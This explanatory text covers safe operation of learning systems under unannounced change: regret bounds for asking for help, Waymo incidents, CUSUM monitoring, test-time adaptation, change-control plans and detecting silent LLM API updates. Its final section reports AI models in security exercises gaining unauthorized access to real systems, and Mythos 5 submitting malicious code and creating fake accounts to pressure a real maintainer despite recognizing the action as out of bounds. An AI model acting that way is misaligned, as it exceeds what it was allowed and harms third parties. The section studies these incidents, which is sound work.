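As the number of rounds T grows, both the regret and the share of rounds with a question approach zero, but the guaranteed decline is slow. If n numbers describe each input, the regret bound shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions can grow almost as fast as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Suppose four numbers describe each of the robot's crossings. For a year of crossings, the algorithm sets p to about 49%, so a person would answer nearly 500 random questions a day, plus those about unfamiliar inputs. Reducing the regret bound tenfold would take about a billion times as many crossings. The theorem shows that safe independence is possible in principle, but a practical system would need stronger assumptions about its problem.

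For unannounced shifts, the main obstacle is the assumption that the mentor's policy is fixed. On the old surface, a good mentor sends the robot across when a car is 50 meters away. On the new surface, the same mentor should tell it to wait. This changes the policy for an identical input, which the theorem rules out. The robot also has little reason to ask, because it has stored many similar inputs for which the answer was "go". If the mentor is a remote operator who doesn't know about the resurfacing either, the answer will still be "go". The robot then has no regret because it does as well as its mentor, even though both are wrong. Adding measured grip to the input removes the contradiction, because "50 meters away on a slippery road" is a different input, which the robot should ask about.

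The payoffs in this model depend only on the current input and action. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes in which actions can have irreversible consequences and nobody resets the agent. There too, both the average regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approach zero.

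### When a whole fleet asks at once

The theory assumes that the mentor always answers immediately. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, learned in San Francisco what can happen when answers don't come immediately. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark over a large area. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

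The cars' rule was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they could ask remote staff to confirm that this was the safest choice. The staff send advice but don't steer the car, which normally proceeds once it has their answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks during its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. On that Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. A surge in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

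Residents filmed Waymo cars standing at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Some had stopped in the middle, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city had heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and he called the company's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening, told cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

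Experts disagreed about the cause at the time. Some suspected that a loss of cellular service had cut the cars off from the remote staff. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" in which too many cars needed help at once. Waymo's account supports Koopman's explanation and doesn't mention lost connections, though both problems could have occurred.

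A small excess of requests can produce long waits. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute, and an outage raises requests from four a minute to twelve. The backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 12 minutes. The stopped cars also become obstacles, which may prompt other cars to request help. An operator who plans for the average number of requests misses this danger, because a shift that affects a whole city makes all the cars uncertain at the same time.

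The fallback itself caused harm. One taxi waiting at an intersection is a nuisance, but many can block a fire engine. Like any other policy, a fallback is safe only under some conditions, and the people who approve it have to consider what happens if the whole fleet uses it at once. Koopman argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

In response, Waymo began updating its whole fleet so that cars receive information about regional power outages and can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures. The update effectively turns one kind of unannounced shift into an announced one, but it won't help with disruptions that nobody reports to the cars.

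### Cars that did not stop

In autumn 2026, Waymo had the opposite problem: its cars kept going where they should not have. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's recall documents list eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 in which cars entered closed freeway lanes, and three more on November 9. On November 10, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Nobody reported a collision or an injury from the closed-lane incidents.

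California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways on November 11. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the department cited similar incidents on May 18, which had already been followed by a restriction and corrective steps. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall over cars that drove past signs for closed ramps. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide.

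Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the closed-lane incidents only to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall. The cars may have failed to recognize the closures, or recognized them and responded wrongly. There is no public evidence of how uncertain the cars were, so nobody outside the company can tell whether having them act cautiously at a lower level of uncertainty would have prevented the incidents. Keeping the cars off freeways is a sensible precaution while the cause is unclear, because it restricts what they can do without relying on their uncertainty.

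### Caution makes the evidence arrive more slowly

Caution also affects the detector. Suppose the alarm still goes off when the robot's CUSUM total, W, reaches 13.8, but the robot also drives more slowly and waits for larger gaps whenever W is at least 8.0. This cuts the risk of an unsafe crossing by a factor of five, from 0.1% to 0.02% on the old surface and from 1% to 0.2% on the new one.

After resurfacing, W reaches 8.0 in about 570 crossings, of which about six are unsafe. Now the robot becomes cautious. If the software keeps scoring crossings as before, the average change in W at a risk of 0.2% is

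0.002 × 2.30 − 0.998 × 0.009 ≈ −0.0044

per crossing. W drifts down, and the robot drops its caution although the road is as slippery as before. The risk returns to 1%, W climbs, and the cycle repeats. The alarm sounds only after an unlucky cluster of unsafe crossings during a cautious spell.

The operator can prevent this by having the CUSUM compare a risk of 0.2% with one of 0.02% while the robot is cautious. An unsafe crossing still adds 2.30, but a safe one subtracts only 0.0018, because safe crossings are now expected on either surface. W then rises by about 0.0028 per crossing, so it takes about 2,070 more crossings, about four of them unsafe, to get from 8.0 to 13.8.

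| Rule | Crossings until alarm | Unsafe crossings by then |
|---|---|---|
| No caution | about 980 | about 10 |
| Caution, CUSUM not adjusted | about 9,500 | more than 40 |
| Caution, CUSUM adjusted | about 2,640 | about 10 |

Caution with an unadjusted CUSUM is worse than no caution, because it delays the alarm by more than a week. With the adjusted CUSUM, caution leaves the total harm about the same but spreads it over 2.6 days instead of one. The total is similar because each unsafe crossing contributes about the same net evidence with or without caution. It adds 2.30, and the safe crossings around it subtract 0.90 in total, whether there are 99 of them (without caution) or 499 (with caution). The net gain is 1.4 per unsafe crossing, so it takes about ten unsafe crossings to reach the alarm threshold of 13.8.

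Starting caution earlier doesn't change this. With a caution threshold of 4.0, the robot would become cautious after about 280 crossings, and the alarm would come after about 3,800, again with about ten unsafe crossings. On the old surface, the robot would also become needlessly cautious about once every two weeks, compared with once in several years at 8.0.

Caution makes harm less frequent, but a monitor that relies only on harmful events still needs about as many of them to detect the shift. As when the robot makes fewer crossings, the extra time helps only if something else reveals the shift first. Near misses remain a less harmful source of evidence, as long as caution reduces them by the same factor as unsafe crossings.

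A cautious robot rarely brakes hard, so the operator could also run the hard-stop test on an empty stretch of road as soon as W reaches 8.0. The test would reveal the new surface after about six unsafe crossings instead of ten.

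## Responding after an alarm

When an alarm goes off, the robot's operator knows that the risk has probably risen, but not why or since when. The operator then has to settle six things, in this order:

1. how to contain the harm;
2. whether a broken sensor or a software fault is to blame;
3. when the change began;
4. which data to quarantine;
5. which remedy to choose;
6. when normal operation may resume.

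### Containing the harm and looking for a fault

Containment comes first because it doesn't require knowing the cause. On the new road surface, each day the robot drives at normal speed during the investigation adds nine unsafe crossings. The operator can keep the robot at the depot, or have it drive 29% slower to restore its old braking distance. Switching a system off is not always safe. When Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts, it lost a warning system.

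The operator should also stop the robot from learning and save its weights, logs and detector totals. Some automatic responses destroy this evidence. For example, DARLING erases all its histories when it restarts.

A dirty sensor and a slippery road can set off the same alarm, but only the slippery road requires a new policy. A few simple tests can help the operator find the cause. The operator can park the robot ten meters from a wall and check whether the range sensor reads ten meters. To look for a software fault, they can run the current software on a few hundred saved sensor records and compare its decisions with the saved decisions. Passing this test doesn't rule out an intermittent fault like Anthropic's compiler bug.

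In a fleet, the pattern of trouble is also informative:

| Where the risk has risen | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One robot, on every street | Its sensors, brakes or tires |
| All robots, on one street | The road surface or the traffic there |
| All robots, on every street | A software update, or a citywide change such as frost |

### Dating the change and quarantining the data

The alarm always comes later than the change. If a CUSUM raises it at crossing n, the most likely change point is the crossing k that maximizes

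ℓ(xₖ₊₁) + ℓ(xₖ₊₂) + … + ℓ(xₙ),

which is the last moment when the total W stood at zero. For the robot, W leaves zero only at an unsafe crossing, so the estimate always falls just before one. The paving crew may have finished during the safe crossings that preceded it. A change point 254 crossings earlier has a tenth of the likelihood, if all the crossings in between were safe. Starting the quarantine a full day before the estimate allows for this and sets aside only 1,000 extra records out of a year's 365,000.

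Braking data, software release dates and the city's paving permits may give a more exact date. Tire wear has no single starting date, so the operator would have to go back to the last period when the risk was clearly acceptable.

Quarantined records are kept in storage but not used for training. Deleting them before the diagnosis is complete would be a mistake. They may be bad records from a dirty sensor, but if the road has changed, they are the only records of the new surface and the older braking data are out of date. The quarantine also has to cover anything the software derived from the suspect records, such as newer weights, replay memories and the detector's reference sample.

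The system for managing medical AI updates tested in *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) has no such quarantine. It adds every new batch of patient records to the training data and retrains the model. In the last round of a sepsis experiment, the researchers supplied 25,000 corrupted records, which made up 51% of the training data. The retrained model caught 43% of sepsis cases, down from 82%. AEGIS rejected that model, but its rule for adding data would still include the corrupted records when training the next one.

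### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Right when | Main danger | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | An update or bad training data caused the problem | The earlier version may be just as wrong about a changed world | Improvements made since then |
| Switch to a stored model | A known regime has returned | Picking the wrong regime | Behavior that suits other conditions |
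| Adapt the current model | The change is limited and feedback is reliable | Forgetting, or learning from bad data | Needless changes to a working model |
| Retrain from scratch | Most old data are misleading, or nobody can separate the good from the bad | Too little new data | Time, computing and any valid data left out |

Once its sensor was clean, rolling back would fix the robot that had trained for ten days on false distances. Rolling back would not help on the new surface, because every earlier version learned to brake on the old one.

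The robot's stored winter model might work well on the new surface, since it brakes early. Using that model on dry roads by mistake makes parcels late, whereas using the summer model on ice causes nine extra unsafe crossings a day, if ice is as slippery as the new surface. The operator should therefore require stronger evidence before switching to a less cautious model.

Retraining from scratch after a false alarm can be harmful. A year of records contains about 365 unsafe crossings, but the first 1,000 crossings after a false alarm contain about one, so a robot trained only on those would learn almost nothing about danger. Even after a real change, it is usually better to keep the old records of how cars move and relearn only the braking.

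Sometimes changing a threshold is enough. Timans and colleagues run a separate bet against each candidate threshold and rule out a candidate when there is strong evidence that its risk is too high. The robot's operator could test minimum gaps of 30, 45 and 60 meters this way. The existing records from the 30-meter rule are enough, because they include the crossings with larger gaps. If the test rules out every candidate, the model itself needs a larger update. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately and doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever one looks best.

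### Models that adapt without labels

Test-time adaptation is a way for a model to update itself during use from unlabeled inputs. It is attractive when labels arrive late or never. Tent, an early method on which many others build, adjusts part of the network to reduce the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p(y|x) · log p(y|x).

Entropy is high when the model spreads probability evenly across the possible answers and zero when it puts all of it on one. Suppose the model is classifying a camera image of a street at dusk and assigns 60% to "car" and 40% to "clear road". The entropy is 0.67. An update that raises "car" to 90% lowers the entropy to 0.33, whether or not there is a car.

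Updates that minimize the entropy of a model's predictions can adapt it to darker images if most of its guesses are right. If many are wrong, the model trains on its own errors and becomes more certain of them. Giving every image the same label with complete confidence also brings the entropy to zero, so the objective does not prevent this. Researchers say a model has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation.

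Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) found in *RDumb* that earlier tests had been too short to reveal many collapses. They built streams of 7.5 million photographs, ten times as long as the usual test, in which one kind of distortion gradually gave way to another. Their method, RDumb, adapts by reducing entropy but restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. The table shows average accuracy for one type of network.

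| Method | Safeguard | Shorter test | Long test, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Tent | None | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | Restores 0.1% of the weights at each step | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | Skips uncertain and repetitive predictions | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | As ETA, plus a penalty for moving away from the original weights | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | As ETA, plus a full reset every 1,000 steps | 46.5% | 38.9% |

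ETA did well on the shorter test but collapsed almost completely on the long one. EATA did not collapse on the long test, but when a vision transformer was used instead, it scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb.

Periodic resets beat more elaborate methods in 2023, but *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single interval is likely to suit every case. The paper reports comparable performance from a method that needs no interval tuning.

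For safety, the drop in performance after a reset matters more than average performance. The task-free robot described earlier makes about 26 extra unsafe crossings while adapting to a new surface. If its operator restored the original weights every week, it would make about 24 extra unsafe crossings a week, or more than 1,200 a year.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, treat adaptation as a temporary measure and try to detect when it stops working. Like the label-free detector of Amoukou and colleagues, their monitor measures how often it flags predictions as likely errors and subtracts the old rate of mistaken flags. It raises an alarm when the result is clearly above the original error rate plus a set tolerance. It flags errors using the adapted model's own uncertainty rather than a second model. After each update, it runs the model on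 1,000 labeled examples from the old regime and finds the uncertainty threshold that best separates wrong answers from right ones.

If the monitor now flags 20% of predictions, and 4% of the old predictions were flagged but correct, the estimated error rate is at least 16%. Updating the threshold is essential because Tent makes a model more confident even when it is wrong, so a monitor with a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer errors.

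Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods with a tolerance of five percentage points and allowed a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm. On images with severe noise, the alarm went off in fewer than 25 steps with every method. It did not go off on unchanged images, or on satellite images whose error rate rose gradually but stayed within the tolerance.

In another experiment, a very high learning rate made Tent collapse. The monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards, even though it relied on the collapsed model's own uncertainty. This probably worked because the model also failed on the labeled examples, which lowered the threshold until the monitor flagged nearly everything.

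The guarantee requires that, after the shift, mistaken flags increase by no more than the share of errors the monitor misses, which nobody can check without labels. When Schirmer and colleagues tried methods that adapt only a network's last layer, the uncertainty-based alarm failed under severe shifts. An alarm based on each image's distance from the nearest class's typical example worked better.

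Neither the adaptation nor the monitor can help with the robot's new surface if the readings at the curb stay the same.

### Checking a new policy before use

Old records can show whether a new policy is safe only if they still describe the world or have gone out of date in a predictable way. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, rely on predictable change. Their method, SPIN, starts from a policy that is known to be safe and works as follows:

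1. Divide the records into a training set and a test set, and use only the training set to find a candidate policy.
2. For each past episode in the test set, estimate how well the candidate and the safe policy would have done.
3. Fit a curve to each policy's estimates over time and extend it into the future.
4. To measure the uncertainty, randomly flip the signs of the estimates' deviations from the curve, refit it, and repeat this many times.
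5. Adopt the candidate only if the lower bound on its future performance is above the upper bound for the safe policy.

The estimates in step 2 give more weight to past actions that the candidate would choose more often than the old policy did. Suppose the robot used to wait 10% of the time in a certain situation and the candidate would wait 80% of the time. Each recorded wait then counts eight times, and a run with three such waits counts 512 times. A few unusual runs can therefore dominate the estimate. The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every possible action, and that requirement conflicts with safety for the same reason random probing does.

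Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each method adopted a policy worse than the safe one, against a target of at most 5%.

| Method | No change | Slow change | Medium change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
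| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

SPIN slightly missed its target at the two higher speeds. The test that assumed no change did worst when change was slow, because faster change made its estimates so noisy that it more often kept the safe policy.

SPIN assumes that each policy's performance follows a regular trend, such as a seasonal cycle. Assuming only that the world changes a little between episodes would not be enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a policy's expected return can range from −100 to 100, and a total change of 0.001 in the transition probabilities can move it by 9.9 in a single episode.

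The method might therefore suit tire wear or the yearly return of frost, but not the overnight paving. Chandak and colleagues exclude sudden jumps, such as those caused by physical damage or upgraded sensors. SPIN also defines safety as doing at least as well as the existing policy. On the new surface, the existing policy makes ten unsafe crossings a day, so a replacement that makes nine could count as safe.

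### Resuming normal operation

After a sudden change, evidence that the new policy is safe has to come from the new conditions. The operator can test the policy on a closed track with the same surface and then allow a limited number of supervised crossings. The operator also needs to revise the safety rules, starting with the robot's 30-meter rule.

To decide when to lift the restrictions, the operator can reverse the bet described earlier, a variant that Timans and colleagues derive for stable conditions. The bettor now bets that the risk is *below* the limit τ, and each crossing multiplies the money by

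1 + λ(τ − z),

where z is 1 for an unsafe crossing and 0 for a safe one. With a limit of 0.2% and λ = 0.5, a safe crossing multiplies the money by 1.001 and an unsafe one roughly halves it. If the operator resumes normal operation when one unit has grown to 20, the chance of ever doing so while the risk is above the limit is at most 5%. The operator can check the total after every crossing.

If the new policy has brought the risk back to 0.1%, this takes about 9,700 crossings on average, or more than three months at 100 supervised crossings a day. Counting near misses instead, with a normal rate of 1% and a limit of 2%, would take about ten days, but it works only if near misses still track real danger. Crossings at reduced speed are evidence only about reduced speed, so the trial has to end with a period at normal speed.

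### Agreeing on updates in advance

US medical device regulation lets a manufacturer settle some of these decisions before anything goes wrong. The manufacturer normally has to submit a significant change to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for review, but it can make changes covered by a predetermined change control plan without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

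A predetermined change control plan describes the permitted changes, gives a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. FDA set out the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August (FDA, 2025). The 2024 version recommends that the protocol state what triggers retraining, such as an observed drift in the data, and how the company will keep its test data away from developers. If a modified model misses its performance criteria and the company cannot resolve the failure, the company must record the failure and not release the change. FDA also asks whether there are criteria for rolling back an update.

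The tests should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. This prevents a slow decline in which ten updates, each one percentage point worse than the last, leave the system ten points worse than the original.

In the guidance's hypothetical example, the manufacturer of an intensive care patient monitor may retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects dangerous instability about as often as before, within a margin fixed in advance. A real example is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original.

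*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or new intended uses. A plan also covers only changes somebody foresaw. The robot's operator could agree in advance on new braking limits for any measured level of grip, but not on a response to a kind of shift nobody has imagined.

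AEGIS automates the decisions in such a plan. It approves a new model, approves it conditionally, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. A separate alarm covers the model already in use, because rejecting a bad update does not make the current model safe.

One round of the sepsis experiment shows a weakness in this approach. Afdideh and colleagues supplied 100 records with extreme values, and the model in use failed on them. AEGIS raised the alarm but approved the new model, which had passed its tests on a fixed set of 4,067 earlier patients. Those results are no evidence that the new model can handle the extreme values the old one failed on, though Afdideh and colleagues argue that the alarm strengthens the case for releasing it.

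## Language models and agents built on them

A manufacturer with a change control plan knows when it updates its own model. A company that rents a language model over the internet often doesn't. Suppose the delivery robot's operator uses such a model as an agent, which means that it can use software tools as well as write text. The agent answers customers and reschedules deliveries. Three kinds of unannounced shift can affect it:

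- The provider alters the model, for example by retraining it or moving it to different chips.
- The user's world changes. The city closes a street, and the agent keeps promising deliveries there.
- The agent's tools, permissions or stakes change during a task. The agent has been practicing on a copy of the dispatch system, and someone connects it to the live fleet.

### Detecting a changed model from one token

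A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities,

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the temperature T sets how random the choice is. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities (at T = 1) along with the chosen token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these numbers to detect changes. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Retraining usually moves all of a model's weights, so it affects the reply to almost any prompt, however unrelated to the purpose of the retraining.

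The probabilities also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because the provider processes each request alongside other people's and on varying chips. The test therefore compares averages:

1. Collect ten replies from before the suspected change and ten from after it.
2. For each token, find the difference between its average log probability before and after, ignoring the sign. The average of these differences is S.
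3. Shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups of ten and recompute S. Repeat this many times.
4. Conclude that the model has changed if very few shuffles give an S as large as the real one.

For a controlled comparison, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small models with public weights by retraining them slightly, removing weights or adding noise. In the table, accuracy is the chance that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5. The costs are for one sample an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

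| What the method compares | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Replies of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions could be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap, but the difference in cost is enormous. The one-token test was also the most sensitive to removed weights. It reliably detected the removal of 0.1% of them, while about 6% had to be removed for the algebra questions to detect it and 50% for the longer replies. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a light form of retraining that changes the weights much less.

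Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each one model served by one company. They found 37 suspected changes.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years observed | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
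| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Most of these rates are based on only a few events. OpenAI's observed rate of zero, for example, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year. No provider confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to questions, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download a fixed copy.

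The survey probably missed many small changes. To limit false alarms, it counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the probability of a typical token has changed by a factor of about 2.7. A fault that affects few requests can also go undetected. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, as at the start of Anthropic's routing fault, a day of hourly samples has an 82% chance of containing none of them.

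### When the provider hides the probabilities

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to dozens of providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) introduced B3IT, a test for changes in a model that needs only the output token, not its log probability. It uses prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probability.

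By the formula above, the odds between two tokens are exp((z₁ − z₂)/T). If the scores are equal, each token appears half the time at any temperature. Now suppose an update raises one score by 0.01. At T = 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At T = 0.001, the odds become about 22,000 to 1, and the other token almost never appears. If one token already has a clear lead, a low temperature instead hides a small change, because the model gives the same reply before and after it.

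To find tied prompts, B3IT tries random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different replies. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, and later takes three new samples of each. If nothing has changed, a prompt with two equally likely replies gives the same reply three times in a row 25% of the time, but all five prompts do so only about 0.1% of the time. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers round the scores and processing adds noise. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 78% had at least one tied prompt.

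On altered copies of nine open-weight models, B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method scored 0.61 at that price and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT is about 30 times cheaper than comparable text-only methods, but more expensive than the log probability test where a provider allows it.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a January 29 redirect of requests from a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different 14-billion-weight one. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint-year, against 0.86 in the earlier survey. The higher rate does not show that changes have become more common, because the second survey selected cheap endpoints and used a different detection rule. It also counted a change only after four days, which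 would be a long delay for an agent that controls robots.

### What providers disclose

Customers would need less of this testing if providers announced their changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored the public documentation of nine companies that build and serve models. The companies earned 44% of the available points on average, with scores ranging from 22% for Meta to 63% for Cohere.

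| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Give models dated or numbered identifiers | 9 |
| Publish safety measurements | 7 |
| Permit outside benchmarking in their terms of service | 3 |
| List which exact version each general name now refers to | 2 |
| Name the exact version used in the safety tests | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Let outsiders verify that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

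General model names are a common source of surprise because the model behind a name can change. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. Customers could learn of the changes from the release notes, but a program that requested the model by name received no warning.

A dated model version is safer but keeps only part of the system constant. A provider can still change the standing instructions, the safety filters or how it routes requests. The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not.

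Abraham and Bucknall argue that better disclosure is technically feasible because some hosts already provide parts of it. Replicate, one of the seven hosting companies in the study, identifies each deployed version by a fingerprint computed from its contents, so a tester can later request exactly that version. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. One author did the scoring and the other checked it. The scores measure what companies publish, not how often their models change.

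### A changed model may be no less safe

A detected change is a reason to test a model for safety, but it doesn't show that the model has become dangerous. One of the suspected changes at Chutes altered the tokens' text but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how the software writes them out. Conversely, a provider could make a model end its answers earlier, and cut off a warning, without affecting the first token.

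Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that each customer define what would count as harm. The customer writes down requirements, such as "login code must pass the security tests", groups the tests by type of risk, and blocks or reviews an update if any group falls short. An overall score can hide a failure in one group. Suppose a customer has 950 ordinary tests and 50 security tests. If an update raises ordinary passes from 855 to 890 but lowers security passes from 50 to 40, the total still rises from 905 to 930.

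They tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change. This is weak evidence, since other prompts also passed in one run and failed in another when repeated unchanged. A prompt that fails 20% of the time still passes five times in a row about a third of the time.

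The share of GPT-4's code that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study behind this well-known figure compared two openly different versions, so it does not support Chishti and colleagues' use of the figure as a case of drift without a version change.

Showing that a model has become less safe takes far more data than showing that it has changed. Twenty one-token replies can be enough to detect a change, but detecting a rise in the share of harmful answers from 0.1% to 1% takes about 1,000 labeled answers. A customer can therefore run the small test every hour and start the larger safety tests when it detects a change. The betting-based monitors of text described earlier can help show how the answers differ. The customer also needs to run safety tests on a schedule, because the system can become less safe while the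 model stays the same.

### When the user's world changes

If the delivery company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a model that learned the old rule still answers "30 days" with full confidence. This is a concept shift, because the correct answer to the same question has changed. The one-token test cannot detect it because the model still gives the same reply to "x".

The usual remedy for a model's outdated knowledge is retrieval, in which software looks up current documents and adds them to the prompt. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue that frequently changing facts belong in such documents and not in a model's weights, because people can then inspect and update them. But the search index may contain an old copy of a refund policy, or the software may pick the wrong document. The answer is then still wrong, and it looks more trustworthy because it cites a source.

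The paper also recommends separating the ability to write text from the authority to act. An assistant could draft a message about a refund, while a separate check determines whether to pay the refund. The paper presents no experiments, so it is unclear how much harm this would prevent. The check has to use the current policy, or it will approve refunds that the assistant offers under an outdated one.

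### When the stakes change during a task

The change from a practice system to a live one is especially dangerous because the agent's instructions and commands can stay the same while the consequences become real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models worked on security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to other organizations.

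People were also slow to notice the incidents. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them in July 2026. The fourth happened in January and went undetected until August, about seven months later. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

A related incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 had been asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations.

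In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The agent changed the stakes itself by turning from the simulated network to a real project.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined this question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the task with simulated tools. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the malicious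 submission and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But its rate of attack did not fall, and it continued the attack in every replay even with all 16 additions.

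The result separates recognizing a regime from behaving suitably in it. The probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(recognize) · P(harm | recognize) + P(not recognize) · P(harm | not recognize).

If an agent causes harm about as often in both cases, better recognition does not reduce harm. It is like a robot that correctly reports a slippery road when asked but still brakes at the same distance as before. However, the answers came from separate runs, so the model may not have reached the same conclusion while working on the task.

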